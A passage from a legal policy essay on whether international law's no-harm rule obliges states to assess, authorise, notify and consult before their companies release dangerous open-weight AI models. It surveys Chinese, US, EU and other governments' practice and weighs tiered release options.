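China's leaders have praised open models even more warmly. At a Shanghai conference on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and presented China as a provider of international public goods, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. A day earlier, 29 countries had founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

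Other parts of the Chinese government have been more cautious. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the national standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. Draft export controls on AI followed in October. CNAS, a Washington think tank, introduced its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by saying that the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing embrace of open weights.

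It is too early to say whether the shift is real. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville writes that the main question is whether the automatic licence for open releases will be little more than paperwork or a new means of control. The consultation closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as proposals on December 3 in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

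Even if China adopts the draft, its reasons will matter for customary law. ChinaTalk sorts the controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. China has also used the catalogue in trade disputes. It added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), calls export control a "sovereign right". Claiming a right to control exports does not mean accepting a duty to control them, because a state can choose not to use a right.

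The Commerce Ministry's warning about malicious code in the hands of non-state actors gives State C slightly more support, because the ministry officially recognizes that a technology leaving China can harm people elsewhere. But in its full statement, which IT之家 reproduces, the ministry relies on China's Foreign Trade Law and common international practice in export control. It does not claim that international law requires the measures.

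Chinese companies have also become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of its Hy4 model before release. They connect these decisions to the proposed ban. Z.ai reviewed its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August, but this was two months before the draft ban appeared, so the draft cannot explain that case. Companies' choices are not state practice, but they show that some precautions are practical.

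### Other governments

The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that on July 23, 2026, the 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), including the United States and China, backed open-source models built with "strong security assurance". This is probably the best evidence of what governments jointly think of open models. State A would stress the support, while State C would stress the condition attached to it, which is some evidence that governments expect care. But a joint statement of this kind is a political commitment, and it does not say what a government must do about a model that lacks such assurance.

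Many governments also depend on open weights for their own projects. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Of these 40, 23 build on an existing open-weight model, including four that also train from scratch, and the other 17 only train from scratch. Japan's publicly supported Rakuten AI 3.0 is built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is built on Qwen. Governments that rely on open weights have little reason to support a rule against open release, though they have good reason to want the models they use to be safe.

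### Has any state made a legal protest?

A protest in legal terms would strengthen State C's case, because it would show that at least one government believes the law requires states to take care over releases. State C might say that State A breached a duty owed to State C by failing to assess a named model before its release. It would probably also ask State A to take steps such as warning hospitals or testing the next model.

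American objections to Chinese models are numerous but of a different kind. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China complain that Chinese developers copied American models, that American businesses are becoming dependent on Chinese technology, and that China is making powerful tools for computer attacks freely available. The last complaint is close to the State A case. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that someone could remove the Z.ai model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But the foreword does not accuse China of breaching international law, and the recommendations cover what the United States should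 do at home and with its allies. Congressional committees do not conduct American diplomacy, so even an explicit legal accusation from one would be weaker evidence than a note from the State Department.

South Korea has come closest to being a real State C. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attackers used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security that was powered by a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson also report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In principle, any of these countries could have made a legal complaint to China.

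No such legal protest is known, but one may exist. States often complain in confidential notes, and a smaller country's protest might receive little attention abroad.

Even if no state has protested an open release, that may not mean states consider such releases lawful. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react is evidence of a state's legal opinion only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Before 2026, few open models were dangerous enough to call for a protest. After an attack, investigators may not know which model the attackers used. A government may also stay silent because it relies on the same models or wants its own companies to remain free to publish.

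Governments have had some diplomatic contact on the issue without making legal claims. The Wire China cites American media reports that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI subjects planned for a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. If the two governments did discuss it, they treated it as a problem for cooperation, which is compatible with a duty of care but does not prove that such a duty exists.

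### What supporters say openness is for

For many governments, the main attraction of open weights is independence from foreign providers. Downloaded weights would still work after an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. They also let a ministry or hospital run a model on its own machines, so its data does not go to a foreign company that a court could force to disclose it. The Atlantic Council gives the example of an American judge who ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it.

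How much independence open weights provide is debatable. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. A country can keep using the weights it has, but it relies on the foreign developer for the next version. Indian businesses face this uncertainty because of China's draft export controls, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty and whether anyone could implement it.

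Cost matters most to poorer countries and smaller organisations. In their July letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), the companies argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying the highest prices for every task. The investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies made a similar case in a letter that month. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

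Supporters also argue that openness makes models safer. Researchers in any country can inspect published weights and test whether the model meets a standard, without trusting its developer or its government. The Wire China calls this a rare advantage in relations between the United States and China. It would also help State C, which could test State A's model for itself, but only after the release.

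The letter argues that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The Hugging Face breach supports this argument. The company said it had to use a Chinese open model because the closed ones restricted cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. A developer could also solve that problem by giving vetted defenders fuller access to a closed model, so the episode is better evidence against indiscriminate restrictions on hosted models than for publishing every capable model. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

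Two human rights support openness more directly. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers". Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The United States has ratified only the first treaty and China only the second, so neither likely State A is fully bound by both.

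It is unclear whether weights count as information under Article 19, just as Vagle finds it unclear whether they are speech under the American constitution. Even if they are information, Article 19 allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect national security, public health or the rights of others. A short safety review of a few very capable models would be much easier to justify than a ban on all open weights. The right to science does not require a government to permit every publication either, and the UN committee that monitors the treaty containing that right connects it with precaution where research may cause serious harm.

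### How the benefits count

The Prevention Articles provide a way to weigh these interests. When the state of origin consults a state at risk, under Article 9 the two are to look for a solution based on "an equitable balance of interests". The factors listed in Article 10 include the degree of risk, the means of reducing it, the cost of prevention, and whether the activity could take place in another way. They also include the importance of the activity, including its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin. Article 10 does not mention benefits to third countries, such as a university in a poor country that relies on the model, but the list is not exhaustive and a court could hardly ignore them.

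These factors affect which precautions are reasonable, but the duty of care still applies. If consultations fail and State A decides to go ahead, Article 9 still requires it to take State C's interests into account. Useful industries are not exempt either, as the Swiss government accepted after the Sandoz accident.

The benefits of openness are a strong reason not to ban a release, but a much weaker reason not to delay it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's release is worth $120 million a year to its users. A permanent ban would cost them that amount every year, while a four-week delay for testing would cost them about $9 million. If the tests had a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem whose repair would prevent $200 million of damage, the expected saving would be $20 million, and the delay would be worthwhile. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the expected saving would be only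 $2 million, and State A could reasonably allow the release sooner. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar principle, that the degree of openness should depend on a rigorous risk assessment.

Other ways of providing access may preserve some of the benefits of open release. A hosted model could give a poor country cheap access, but the country's government would still depend on the developer, so State A cannot assume that hosting is an adequate substitute. State C also cannot assume that every benefit requires releasing the weights on the first day.

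Article 10 also makes the complaining state's own standards relevant. If State C lets its companies publish equally capable models without testing them, State A can fairly ask why it should have done more. The United States would face this problem if it complained that China had failed to test a model before release, because the US review programme is voluntary and US officials have resisted regulation. So would South Korea if it promoted domestic open models without similar checks. The inconsistency would weaken a claim about how much testing was reasonable, but it would not excuse State A from acting on a specific warning of a coming attack.

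## What would a diligent state do before a release?

If the no-harm rule covers open-weight releases, then before its company published a very capable model, State A would probably have to find out what the model can do, have the legal power to delay its release, tell other governments about any serious danger, and take their interests into account. It would owe far less for an ordinary model, and it could approve even a dangerous one over other states' objections. These requirements come from the Prevention Articles and from recent texts about the environment. No court has applied them to AI, so extending them to model weights is an inference.

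### Preventing harm or minimising it

Under Article 3, preventing harm comes before minimising the risk of it. If a state cannot fully prevent the harm, the International Law Commission requires it to reduce the possibility of harm to the lowest point.

In the articles, "prevent" must mean preventing harm while the activity goes ahead, because they deal with lawful activities that usually matter to the economy of the state of origin, and they let that state proceed without its neighbours' consent. A stricter reading would forbid every risky release, since State A could always prevent misuse by keeping the weights private.

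The "appropriate measures" in Article 3 are mostly the steps in the later articles. The Commission adds that the state should pass laws incorporating accepted international standards. Özcan and colleagues found no such standards for open releases when they surveyed the field in mid-2025, so State A would have had to write its own. The Commission also expects the operator to pay for prevention and the state to pay for supervision, so State A's company would pay to test its model and State A would pay the officials who check the results.

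### What fixes the level of care

Three recent texts list the factors that determine how much care a state owes: the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's 2024 climate opinion, and *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists. All three concern the environment, so State C could use them only by analogy. The Tribunal's opinion deals with the sea, and the resolution covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace.

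A diligent state would first assess the degree of risk. The International Court of Justice considers the probability and severity of harm together, and the required care rises with both. The Court also requires states to assess the cumulative effects of activities that may look insignificant individually. This would help State C in the earlier example of ten companies that each add a small amount of danger, because State A could not approve all ten releases by assessing each one separately.

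Scientific knowledge is another factor, and a state has to seek it out. In the Court's view, a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not been diligent, even if the science is uncertain. On biological attacks, for example, one trial with mid-2025 models found no significant effect on novices, but that would not entitle State A to ignore signs that a much stronger model could help a trained biologist.

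The Court expects states to use readily available technology to address a risk, taking cost into account. Safety tests for models are available, and government testers have completed them in about a week. Safeguards that survive tampering are not yet readily available. Özcan and colleagues describe several, including methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but consider them early-stage and technically demanding. State A could therefore be at fault for not requiring safety tests, but hardly for not requiring safeguards that survive tampering.

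International rules and standards also count, even if they are not binding. Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) explains that, according to the Court, full compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state has substantially met its customary duties too. No comparable treaty on AI exists, so State A, unlike a government accused of neglecting the climate, cannot point to compliance with one as evidence of its care.

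The last factor is capacity, and the demands on a state increase as it develops. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to act. That exception would not protect State A if it is home to a leading AI company, but it might protect State F, where someone modifies the model and reposts it.

State A would not have the final say on whether it was diligent. According to Columbia Law School, both courts treat due diligence as an objective standard, and the Tribunal held that it does not depend largely on a state's discretion. But due diligence is only a standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation. A court would use the factors to decide how hard State A had to try only after State C had shown that State A owed it a duty.

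### Authorising the release

Article 6 requires State A's permission before a hazardous activity begins. The International Law Commission leaves the form of permission to each state, so State A could give standing permission for all models below a certain level of ability and decide individually only on models above it.

Some screening of this kind is unavoidable. In 2026, developers were adding about 200 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen to Hugging Face each day. If each version needed a week of testing, about 1,400 tests would be under way at any time for Qwen alone.

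Permission is also necessary for a major change to a hazardous activity, and for a change that makes a harmless activity hazardous. Suppose State A's company runs a model on its own servers for six months without trouble, then decides to publish the weights. The model is the same, but the company can no longer monitor users or close accounts once the weights are public. State A should treat publication as a new decision and not assume its approval of the hosted version still applies.

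Article 6 also applies to activities that began before a state adopted the requirement. This works for an old factory, which the state can inspect and close, but it achieves little for weights that are already public.

### Assessing the danger

Article 7 requires State A to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The company can carry out the assessment under official guidelines, as operators normally do. But the International Law Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate the assessment and accept responsibility for its conclusions. If the company reports that its model is harmless and State A's reviewers agree without checking, State A cannot put all the blame on the company. An honest mistake after a careful review would be different, because due diligence does not guarantee the right answer.

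Neither the Commission nor the Court prescribes the content of an assessment in detail. The Commission points to a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment across borders, which requires developers to describe reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. They must also explain their methods and assumptions, admit gaps in knowledge and provide a summary for non-specialists. A report on model weights could follow the same outline. It would compare open release with hosted access and with no release, explain how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and list the attacks they could not test. The testers would have to remove the model's refusals before testing, since an attacker can do so.

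The main difficulty is that State A does not know who the victims would be. Someone assessing a factory knows which countries are downstream, but a published model could be used against any country. State A could instead assess types of victim, such as a hospital with old software and nobody watching its network at night. Tests against State A's own hospitals might be misleading if those hospitals were better defended than State C's.

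Of these steps, assessment probably has the firmest basis in customary law. The International Court of Justice treats environmental impact assessment as one form of a more general duty of states to assess risks to the environment. According to Columbia Law School, the Tribunal went further and considered that such procedural duties may matter as much as substantive standards, or more. After these opinions, it is harder than it once was to describe the requirement as a progressive trend, at least for environmental risks.

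### Notifying every state at once

If the assessment reveals a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires State A to notify the states likely to be affected. It must send them the technical information behind the assessment, including its own analysis. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before making its decision.

The International Law Commission was considering harm to a few neighbouring states and assumed that governments would contact each other directly, but a dangerous open release could affect all 192 other members of the United Nations. The Institute of International Law faced a similar problem with damage to the atmosphere or the high seas, which concerns everyone. Its resolution tells states to notify "all other States", including through competent international organisations. State A could likewise send one notice through the United Nations. The international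 network of government AI institutes would be quicker, but it had only ten members when it launched in 2024, so State C might not be among them.

The six-month wait is a bigger problem. Because at least one of the 192 governments would almost certainly reply late or not at all, State A would have to wait the full six months before every release. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so another developer might publish an equivalent model in that time.

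In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost the model's users about $9 million and had an expected benefit of $20 million. A six-month delay would cost them $60 million, so it would be worthwhile only if the longer wait made a useful reply much more likely.

State A could reasonably argue that customary law does not require the full six months. According to Columbia Law School's description of the climate opinion, states must notify and consult in good faith where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is needed to decide on preventive measures. That description includes no fixed waiting period. A four-week deadline, with an extension for any government that gave specific reasons, would probably be easier to defend than either six months or no notice.

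### Consulting without helping attackers

Any state concerned can ask for consultations under Article 9, and the parties should agree on a time limit at the start. The International Law Commission cites the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal insisted that consultations be genuine. State A would have to be willing to change its plans if State C made a good case. State C could not block the release, however. The Commission recognised that an affected state might use talks in bad faith to stall a project.

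A candid notice could itself be dangerous, because if State A told 192 governments exactly how its model breaks into a hospital network, one of them might use the method or let it leak. Article 14 lets State A withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. It does not mention danger to third countries, but State A's own hospitals probably use the same software, so the security exception would normally justify withholding the method. State A would still have to give as much information as it could, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm.

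State A could give different recipients different amounts of detail. Every government would learn that the model can take over weakly defended networks and that hospitals should install a particular update before March 1. National cyber-security agencies that asked for more would learn which products were vulnerable. Only the manufacturer would receive the working exploit. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar role for government AI institutes, which would turn sensitive findings into guidance for other countries without making critical vulnerabilities public.

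Criminals would learn from even the general notice that the model was worth waiting for. This drawback is probably small, since developers usually advertise what their models can do.

Article 13 also provides for states to inform the public likely to be affected, at home and abroad, and to seek its views. State A could publish a summary of the assessment, without the details it was withholding from other governments, and invite comments during the same four weeks.

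### Deciding after the consultation

In the talks, the states should seek an equitable balance of interests under Article 10. The relevant factors include the benefits of the activity, the cost of precautions, and how far the affected states are willing to contribute to that cost. The International Law Commission starts from the principle that the operator or the state of origin pays, but an affected state may contribute if it wants more protection than it is entitled to.

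Suppose State A plans a four-week delay, enough time for a well-run hospital to update its software. State C's hospitals need seven weeks because many of their machines are old. State C could offer engineers, or money towards the company's losses, in return for the additional three weeks. If State A refused such a cheap and effective offer without giving a reason, it would be hard to believe that it had taken State C's interests into account. If State C offered nothing and demanded an indefinite delay, State A could more easily justify going ahead.

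### What the law already requires of developers

No existing law includes all these steps, but several include some. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese providers.

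The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model, provided the licence is free and open and the weights are public. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

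Özcan and colleagues add that a voluntary code of practice under the Act advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Open models are hard to monitor once released, so the code emphasises safeguards and clear documentation beforehand.

The Act would still leave State C only partly protected. A developer can release a model without the Commission's permission. The Commission can later order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, but by then the weights have spread. The developer has to assess risks "at Union level", and State C may be outside the Union. The Act also does little about people who modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

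In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

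California's law would help show that the United States had taken some care, because international law treats a regional government's conduct as the conduct of the country. But it relies on disclosure and gives officials no power to delay a release. Its threshold could also exclude dangerous models. Kimi K3 was thought to fall below the threshold even though it could attack weakly defended networks, so a Californian company could publish a similar model without being covered.

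China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues report that these rules apply to both open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing for unexpected abilities. The rules govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they barely cover a foreigner who downloads the weights. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 would at least require a licence for the most capable open releases, although the licence would be automatic.

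Current standards are only one of the factors that determine due diligence. They give State A some basis to argue that no state can owe more than the strictest existing law requires, and that none of these laws makes a developer wait for approval. But the *Alabama* tribunal did not accept that a government's own statutes limit its duties.

### Releasing models in tiers

A state with the power to delay a release also needs options between allowing it and forbidding it. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach that supplies them. Government institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and how openly a developer could release a model would depend on how safe it could show the model to be. The developer might present a "safety case", a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence.

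Most models would remain fully open. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to credentialed researchers, as some medical databases, such as the UK Biobank, do with patients' data. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment, called a sandbox, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release under any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

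The proposal is meant for developers and institutes and is not presented as law, but it fits Article 10, under which it matters whether the activity could be carried out by other means. If a sandbox gave researchers most of what they needed, State A would find it harder to explain why full publication was necessary.

Vetted downloads, the middle tier, are less secure than they look. Suppose 200 researchers receive the weights and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. State A should therefore prefer the sandbox for a model whose publication would be seriously dangerous, and treat vetted downloads as a way to gain time, which could still be valuable if hospitals used it to repair their systems.

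Deciding who counts as credentialed is also a problem. A university in a rich country can prove its standing more easily than an independent researcher in a poor one. Checks that rely on reputation could exclude many of the people who benefit most from open models.

### Three regimes in the State A case

Suppose State A could choose no review, a voluntary testing programme, or a mandatory assessment with power to delay release. The table gives the likely result of each option for a weak model and for one that can take over a poorly defended network. These results are inferences from the Prevention Articles and the environmental sources, assuming that the no-harm rule applies.

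| Regime | Weak model | Highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Probably sufficient, if State A monitors what such models can do | Probably insufficient |
| Voluntary testing | Probably sufficient | Doubtful, because it depends on the company's cooperation |
| Mandatory assessment with power to delay | More than the rule requires | Probably sufficient, if State A uses its powers properly |

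State A would probably meet its duty without reviewing models before release, as long as its companies published only weak ones. But it must keep identifying dangerous activities on its territory, so someone in its government would have to follow the research and notice when models became more dangerous.

Once they had, the lack of any review would be very hard to defend. State A would not know whether the model could attack hospitals, although it could have found out with a week of testing. It would have given no authorisation, made no assessment and issued no warning. If the group in State B then used the model against State C's hospitals, State A could still contest causation, but it would have almost no evidence of diligence.

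Voluntary testing is better for public safety but puts State A in an awkward legal position. Suppose the company submits its model and the testers find that it can take over a weakly defended network in one attempt in ten. If the company agrees to wait a month while hospitals update their software, State A may well have met the standard, because a court would judge what its government actually did. If the company publishes the next day, State A knows about the danger but has no power to act. The test results would be State C's best evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

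The company could also refuse the test. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has the most to lose from an official report, so officials may never see the models that most need testing. State A could strengthen a voluntary programme with an emergency power to stop any release that its officials had good reason to fear. For the worst cases, this would be almost equivalent to the mandatory regime, provided officials learned about them in time.

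Under the mandatory regime, the company gives State A the model four weeks before the planned release. In the first week, the testers discover what the model can do to hospital networks. State A delays publication for another four weeks, warns other governments and sends the details to the software's manufacturer, which issues an update. State C asks for more time, but State A refuses and gives its reasons. The release goes ahead, and the group in State B attacks a hospital in State C that never installed the update. People are hurt, but State A has probably not breached the rule.

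The same law would not protect State A if it existed only on paper. The International Court of Justice requires states to pass legislation and to exercise adequate vigilance in making the regulatory system work. Reviewers might approve every model automatically, test models only with their refusals in place, or count only harm to State A's own residents. In each case, State A would have followed the procedure without using it to prevent harm abroad.

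Requiring an assessment before every release of a weak model would not be worth the effort, and a student who posts a small translation model should not have to wait for a government laboratory to assess it. State A could exempt weak models and still satisfy the rule. It would have to base the exemption on what models can do, use training computation only as a rough first filter, and lower the threshold if new techniques made smaller models dangerous.
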